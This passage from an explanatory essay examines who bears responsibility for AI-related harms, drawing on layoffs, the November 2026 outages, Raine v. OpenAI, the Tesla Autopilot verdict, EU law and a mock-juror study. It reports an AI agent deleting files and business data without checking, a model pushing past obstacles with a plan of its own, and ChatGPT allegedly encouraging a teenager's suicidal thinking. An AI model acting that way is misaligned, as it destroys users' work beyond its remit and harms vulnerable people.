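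The management explanation works better for what happened next. An employee admitted that the chatbot's answer had been misleading, but the airline still refused the refund. It could have made the same decision about a misprinted leaflet. If it had honoured the answer, Moffatt would have lost nothing.

### Jobs lost to AI

AI is much harder to separate from management when people lose jobs. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI, reported that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected from pre-pandemic growth. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reported that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers wrote that the missing workers "aren't being laid off" but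 were never hired.

The researchers caution that AI may not fully explain the gap, because higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may have contributed. The figure also depends on the assumption that white-collar jobs would have kept growing as they did from 2005 to 2019. A correction after over-hiring should only bring employment back to its old path, not 1.5 million below it, so something else is probably involved, which could be AI or interest rates.

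The evidence that AI affects people starting their careers is better. In the year to June 2026, the share of job advertisements for entry-level posts was 3% to 8% below its recent average in industries that use AI widely, but barely changed in the economy as a whole. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, links the degree subjects most exposed to AI with a fall of 5 percentage points in new graduates' initial employment and a 13% fall in their earnings. But Darling (2026), in *The Tinder-ization of the job market*, points out that the timing of the fall in graduate employment does not match the spread of AI.

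Employers' own explanations are less reliable. Companies in the United States announced 75,321 job cuts in November 2026, according to *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), a monthly count by the firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) reports that companies attributed 28% of these cuts to AI and a third to market and economic conditions. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) puts the cuts blamed on AI at 20,992, more than 16 times as many as in October. AI did not improve that much in a month, so the jump more likely reflects when a few large companies announced their plans, some of which run for years. Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to use automation to cut its product-supply staff by 20% to 30% by 2030.

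These numbers are also small compared with ordinary layoffs, which Darling says regularly exceed 1.5 million a month. Employers blamed AI for 142,393 announced cuts from January to November, less than 1% of eleven months of layoffs at that rate. The comparison is rough because not every announced cut leads to a layoff.

Some firms cite AI for cuts they would have made anyway, a practice that critics call "AI washing". According to *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (2026), even Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has acknowledged that technology executives do this. Citing AI makes a chief executive sound more forward-looking than admitting to hiring too many people. Tangermann (2026), in *90 Percent of Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity*, reports that more than 90% of surveyed executives said AI had had no effect on employment. This doesn't prove that the remaining executives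 were lying about their layoffs, because a small number of firms could be responsible for all the cuts that AI caused.

A firm may also cut jobs to pay for AI. The researcher Mark Ma and colleagues studied hundreds of announcements by American public companies. In Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), Ma writes that some of the companies began laying people off before they invested in AI, to free up money for it. These people might have kept their jobs without AI, but their layoffs don't show that AI could do their work.

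Applying the substitution test to layoffs means estimating how many jobs the firm would have cut without AI. Suppose two otherwise identical insurers each have 1,000 staff and the same fall in sales. One uses AI, cuts 100 jobs and attributes all the cuts to AI. The other doesn't use AI and cuts 80. AI then explains about 20 of the first insurer's cuts, and falling sales explain the other 80. Real firms are never this similar, so researchers would need to compare many of them.

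An outsider can still ask a company which work the AI has taken over. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that Challenger, Gray & Christmas and the labour-data firm Lightcast expect companies that cite AI in a plan to name the work it changes. An outsider can check an insurer's claim that software now reads the claim forms that 20 clerks used to read, but can't check a statement like "We are becoming an AI-first company" in the same way.

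Even when AI takes over the work, managers decide what happens to the staff. They could retrain the 20 clerks or wait for people to leave. The common phrase "AI took their jobs" leaves out this decision. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) suggests that active verbs like "says" encourage people to see a program as somebody who acts on purpose. The software is still one of the causes of the job losses if the firm would have kept the clerks without it.

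### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA). The FAA outage led to the longest nationwide halt to departing flights in 25 years. Many people suspected AI. On 17 November, Fortune ran a headline saying that readers' bank accounts and airline tickets were "under attack from rogue AI". The headline appears beside *'Economic expansions don’t die of old age; they’re murdered'* (Gioino, 2026).

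Officials and companies gave more ordinary explanations. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Microsoft found a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer, and said its outage did not stem from "AI / agents". JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. The government said there was no sign that the outages were linked or that an attack had caused them.

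Seven outages in a week are weak evidence of a common cause. Suppose an average of three large organisations suffer such an outage each week, independently of one another. Only about one week in 30 would have seven or more, but the chance of at least one such week in a year is about five in six. Journalists also report more outages once people are worried about them. Trouble signing in to a hotel's website, for example, would hardly have made national news on its own.

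Old equipment may be a better explanation for some of the trouble. *What's Behind the String of Tech Outages Disrupting Business and Travel* (McMillan, 2026) quotes Anne Neuberger, a former White House security adviser, describing the FAA's systems as "known to be ancient". The agency also halted departures nationwide in January 2023, after contractors accidentally deleted files while working on a database. That is some evidence that such failures can happen without AI. But to make a good case that the new failure was a management problem, someone would have to show that a particular decision, such as putting off a replacement, led to it.

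AI probably did contribute to the NSA's outage, but indirectly. In October, AI had helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and organisations hurried to install patches before attackers could use the flaws. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that this patching had caused some systems, including the NSA's, to "not come back up". The NSA said only that the network had gone down during scheduled routine maintenance. Microsoft did not say what its fix was for, so we can't tell whether AI played a similar part there.

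If human researchers had found the same flaws and issued the same alert, the NSA would presumably have installed the same patches, and its network would have failed the same way. So the use of AI doesn't explain why a particular patch went wrong, though it may explain why so many patches arrived at once. Suppose one patch in 500 brings down a system. An organisation that installs 100 patches a month will have an outage about every five months. If AI finds so many flaws that the organisation has to install 500 patches a month, it will have about one outage a month, even if its staff are as careful as before. If they hurry and the risk per patch doubles, it will have about two.

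Managers can reduce the risk by trying each patch on a spare system first or installing it on a few machines at a time, but every day of testing leaves the flaw open. Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that AI is not quite as good at fixing flaws as at exploiting them. An agency that waits a week may avoid an outage but suffer a break-in, so installing a patch in a hurry isn't always bad management.

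## Who should prevent the harm when design and use both contribute?

What caused a harm, who is to blame for it, and who can most cheaply and reliably prevent it are separate questions that can have different answers. If a faulty patch brings down an agency's network, the patch is a cause of the outage. The staff who installed it may not be to blame if they had good reason to hurry. The company that wrote the patch may be in the best position to prevent the next outage, since it can test the patch once on behalf of all its customers.

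People already separate cause from blame to some extent. When the user in Carro and Lagnado's story ordered an AI to hack bank accounts, participants rated the AI's causal role at 62 out of 100 and its blame at 47. People are less used to asking who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called this party the "cheapest cost avoider", and it may not be the party who behaved worst.

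Suppose 100,000 people use an agent, and each year 200 of them lose data worth $10,000 each. The maker could spend $200,000 a year to block deletions outside the project folder, which would prevent 150 of the losses. Users could instead each pay $10 a year for hourly backups. If half of them did, and the backups always worked, they would spend $500,000 a year and prevent about 100 losses. The maker's fix costs less and prevents more losses, even if every user who lost data was foolish not to have a backup.

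The answer changes if the agent's job is to edit a hospital's records. The maker can't block access to the records without making the agent useless, but the hospital can give the agent a copy to work on and require a staff member to approve the changes.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT for months. His parents sued OpenAI in August for wrongful death, negligence and strict products liability, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product has to pay for the harm it causes even if the maker was careful.

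The parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thinking and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also say that OpenAI's monitoring system repeatedly flagged his messages but nobody intervened, and that OpenAI could have blocked such conversations, as it blocks requests for copyrighted material. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* adds their claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model he used, despite concerns about flattery and safety.

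In a November 2025 court filing, OpenAI listed "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" as possible causes of Adam Raine's death, as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause*. It said that Raine should not have used ChatGPT without a parent's consent or bypassed its protective measures, according to Davies (2025), in *OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused teenager’s suicide, claims 16-year-old misused chatbot*. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he'd had suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

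Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts are evidence about the cause, because they suggest that he would have been at risk without ChatGPT. But they don't show that ChatGPT made no difference. A bad conversation may do the most harm to somebody already at risk, in which case the illness and the chatbot would interact.

ChatGPT's 100 appeals to seek help show that the safeguards often worked. To judge whether it did more good than harm, a court also needs to know what it wrote the rest of the time. OpenAI can fairly ask the court to consider the full chats too. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objects that the parents' complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that "require more context", and says it gave the court the transcripts under seal.

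The points about consent and bypassed safeguards concern blame. They are weaker for a teenager in a crisis than for a healthy adult, because the teenager is less able to follow the terms of use.

"Unforeseeable" is the hardest of OpenAI's words to defend. The company had a rule against using ChatGPT for self-harm and safeguards for conversations about suicide, so it evidently expected some users to have them. It later estimated that 0.15% of users have such conversations each week, which would be about 1.35 million people at the 900 million weekly users it reported in February 2026. Still, a company can foresee that these conversations will happen without being able to prevent a particular death. Ending every conversation that mentioned suicide would also turn away people who might have accepted help.

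OpenAI has since changed how its models respond to people in distress, and it introduced parental controls in September 2025. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes notifications that alert parents to safety concerns about a teenager's use. These changes are some evidence that OpenAI was able to do more, but they don't prove that it was negligent before. American courts generally don't let juries treat later improvements as proof of earlier negligence, because that would discourage companies from making them.

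No court has decided who is right. Early in 2026, Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* noted that the court had not resolved duty, defect or causation. By the end of February, California's courts had joined the case with other lawsuits about ChatGPT and mental health. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that there were about two dozen lawsuits by July, when lawyers told the judge to expect 50 or more, and that the litigation could last for years.

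Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight more states did so on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. The states also point out that some of its safeguards are easy to get around. OpenAI cites a bypassed safeguard as evidence of misuse by the customer, while the states treat it as evidence of a weak product, and both can be right about the same conversation.

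### A driver and a carmaker

Another jury has had to divide responsibility between a user and a maker. In April 2019, a Tesla Model S drove through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides and badly injured Dillon Angulo, who was standing beside the parked vehicle. The driver, George McGee, had switched on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and was reaching for a dropped phone.

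Tesla blamed McGee alone. McGee had been speeding with a foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the car's speed. Tesla argued that no car at the time would have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs answered that Tesla let people use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, did too little to make them keep watching, and encouraged them to trust it too much.

In August 2025 the federal jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million, with Tesla's share about $43 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict. Other juries have sided with Tesla, including two in California that decided separate Autopilot lawsuits in 2023.

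The jury judged McGee two thirds at fault, but that figure can't measure how much of the crash he caused. If the jury was right, the crash required both an inattentive driver and a product that did too little about inattention.

The percentages also don't determine who should act next. McGee deserved most of the blame but could have prevented only this crash, whereas a carmaker can alter every car it has sold. Nobody had to decide that the drivers were innocent before Tesla recalled about two million vehicles in the United States in December 2023, mostly through a software update, to strengthen Autopilot's checks on drivers. NHTSA had concluded that the existing controls might not be enough to prevent misuse.

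### Misuse that a maker could have expected

A maker might still object that it can't be responsible for people who ignore the instructions. The law partly answers this with the idea of foreseeable misuse, which is use that falls outside the instructions but that the maker could reasonably have expected.

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems. The Act requires makers of high-risk systems to assess the risks of such misuse as well as those of proper use. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and its instructions tell recruiters to read every application. The company can expect that some busy recruiters will reject low-ranked applicants without reading their applications, so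 it has to assess that risk despite the instructions.

The Act also requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to follow the instructions and assign competent, trained people to oversee it. The maker has to design the system so that those people can stay aware of automation bias. This division is sensible because the organisation can choose and train the overseers but can't redesign what they see on the screen.

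As passed in 2024, the EU's AI Act also gave companies that make or use AI a broader duty to do what they could to ensure that their staff understood it well enough. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed removing this duty and having governments and the Commission encourage AI literacy instead, partly because a single rule for all companies burdened smaller ones. Too much shouldn't depend on either approach, since flawed AI advice misled even doctors who had taken a course on AI.

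The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers liability after harm has occurred. It applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. Injured people won't have to prove that the maker was careless, but they will have to show that the product was defective and caused the damage. Courts can presume either one when the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.

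Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a product when deciding whether it is defective. The directive's preamble gives lapses of concentration and the behaviour of children as examples of what a maker should expect. A court can still reduce the compensation if the injured person was partly at fault. If somebody else, such as a careless employer, was partly at fault, the maker remains liable to the victim in full.

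The directive leaves out some of the harms people blame on AI. It covers destroyed data only if the data were not for professional use. If an AI agent deletes a family's photographs, the family could have a claim. A firm that loses a project in the same way would have to rely on its contract or on other law.

Under AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A Canadian tribunal understood Air Canada to be making a similar argument about its chatbot. The California law still lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, so a company can argue that the user was to blame.

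### Where the AI's share of the blame goes

Laws like AB 316 are meant to return responsibility to people and companies, but they don't determine which ones. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking 199 Americans to act as jurors. Each read two of four invented cases, about a fake kidnapping, a dangerous diet, a leaked manuscript and some lost data. They divided the fault among the victim, the person using the AI, the company that deployed it and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

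In the first round, 36% of participants assigned some of the fault to the AI in at least one case. The table shows how one of them, who had read about the leaked manuscript, changed their answer. The middle column shows what the new answer would have been if the company had simply taken over the AI's share.

| | First answer | If the company took the AI's share | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
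| Victim | 10% | 10% | 25% |
| Company | 40% | 55% | 30% |
| User | 35% | 35% | 45% |
| AI | 15% | – | – |

Suppose the victim lost $100,000 and each defendant pays only for its own share. If the company had taken over the AI's share, it would owe $55,000 and the user $35,000. Under the participant's second answer, the company owes $30,000 and the user $45,000. If the user has no money, the victim gets $30,000 instead of $55,000.

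This example was extreme, but not the only one. In 71 (73%) of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, the victim or the user ended up with noticeably more of the fault than before. Part of that increase is arithmetic, because the remaining shares must add up to 100%, so a participant who keeps them in the same proportions will raise them all. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed for this, blame had still moved to the victim or the user in 26 of 95 answers (27%).

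The lower figure is the better measure of a bias, though it may still be too high. Everybody had to leave the AI out the second time, so no group divided the fault twice among the same four parties. Some of the 26 may simply have changed their minds. In the kidnapping and diet cases, the researchers also wrote the story so that the company did nothing to cause the harm, and a juror could sensibly refuse to give the company the AI's share of the fault.

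The participants took prevention into account when they assigned fault. They had also judged whether each party contributed to the harm, and usually whether that party was obliged and able to prevent it. Among parties who had contributed without meaning to, the one with more of the obligation and ability to prevent the harm received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, against 58% if the shares of fault had been randomly reshuffled.

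The lost-data case resembled that of the 48,218 deleted files. An AI deleted business data from a shared server without checking with anybody, and the server's manager had ignored two emails recommending backups and labels. Once participants could no longer blame the AI, they assigned an average of 41% of the fault to the manager, who was also the victim. That may be fair, but a victim's share of the fault usually reduces their compensation, and in some American states a victim who is even slightly at fault gets nothing.

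Nguyen and colleagues suggest making companies and users who were careless with generative AI "jointly and severally" liable. The victim could then collect everything the defendants owe from any one of them, so in the example above the company would have to pay the full $75,000 if the user couldn't. Jurors might invent some fault for a rich company just so the victim got paid, but when the researchers explained rules of this kind to participants, very few changed their answers enough to alter the legal result. The proposal wouldn't help when the blame moves only to the victim, which happened in 23 of the 97 answers. The researchers also concede that it could be costly for small AI companies.

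### What makers can foresee

The best argument for giving makers the main duty to prevent harm is that they see far more failures than any customer does. A person who loses files to an agent may think it a freak accident, while the maker may have hundreds of similar reports. Dobbe (2025) makes this argument in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a reply to the first *International AI Safety Report*, which had described malfunctions as a source of unintended harm to users. Dobbe asks whose intentions matter, since lay users often can't realistically be expected to spot a built-in malfunction, but developers who know such malfunctions occur can foresee them. Dobbe concludes that the people who develop or deploy the system should be responsible for preventing the harm, and warns that focusing on users can turn them into a "moral crumple zone", where they take the blame for failures they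 had little control over.

This argument depends on what the maker knew and when. It is stronger for a weakness that has appeared in hundreds of reports than for one nobody has seen before. After Anthropic left out training that rewarded models for stopping, it had reason to expect that some would push past obstacles, but less reason to expect the particular plan that Mythos 5 devised. Still, a maker can limit the damage without predicting the exact failure, as carmakers do by fitting seat belts.

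Makers can also spread the cost. Nguyen and colleagues quote a 1944 opinion in which California Supreme Court Justice Roger Traynor argued that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and distribute the cost among the public. A developer who loses a year's work may have no insurance, while a company with a million customers could cover the loss by charging each slightly more.

An AI can also be compared with an employee. An employer generally has to pay for harm that its staff do in the course of their work, even if it gave them sensible instructions. If a company could avoid this liability by replacing a clerk with an agent, it would have a legal incentive to use AI even where the agent was no safer. On this argument, the duty falls on whoever deploys the agent, which may be the customer's employer rather than the company that trained the model.

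### The case for duties on users and employers

Employers know things that a model's maker can't, such as whether a folder contains holiday photographs or the only copy of the payroll, or whether the person approving the agent's commands has been awake for 20 hours. Dobbe puts more emphasis on makers, but he also argues that nobody can establish whether a model is safe without considering the setting in which people use it. Airlines, for instance, can safely use weather forecasts that are sometimes wrong, because they can update the forecasts with live measurements and pilots are trained to respond to sudden changes.

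Employers also decide what an agent can reach, and limiting that access is often the easiest precaution. An engineer may need only a few minutes to give an agent a copy of a database instead of the original. A clear prohibition can also help, as it did with Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's replays. Only an employer can withdraw a target that rewards staff for using AI as often as possible.

The maker of a model that anyone can download may have very little control over it after release. It can't watch how people use their copies or force them to install a safer version, and a customer may have removed the safeguards. The customer is then much better placed to prevent the harm, although the maker can still consider this loss of control before releasing the model.

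The other argument is that firms have less reason to prevent harm if the maker always pays for it. Suppose a firm can check an agent's plan for $100 of staff time, and the check reduces the expected loss from $400 to $150. A firm that bears its own losses will check, because it spends $100 to save $250. If the maker always pays for the damage, the firm spends $100 and saves nothing, so it has a reason to skip the check. The maker will then have to raise its prices, and careful customers will help pay for the damage that careless ones cause.

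Economists call this problem moral hazard, and it is most serious when money can make up for the loss. It is much less of a worry in a case like Raine's, since nobody takes less care of their own life because their family might win a lawsuit. Even a firm entitled to compensation would usually rather keep its files, because a lawsuit is slow and can't restore lost work.

If users always bear the loss, a maker has less reason to spend money on a safer product, especially when customers can't tell which product is safer before they buy it. Until it first deletes a project, an agent that does so once in 10,000 jobs looks the same as one that never does.

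A common solution is to hold makers liable for defective products but reduce the compensation of victims who failed to take a reasonable precaution. The EU directive works roughly like this. This approach gives both sides a reason to be careful, though much depends on which precautions courts consider reasonable. The test for proper use can help them decide. In the case of the developer whose files Claude Code deleted, a court that applied the test might reduce compensation because the developer had no remote copy, but not because the developer failed to stop the script in time.
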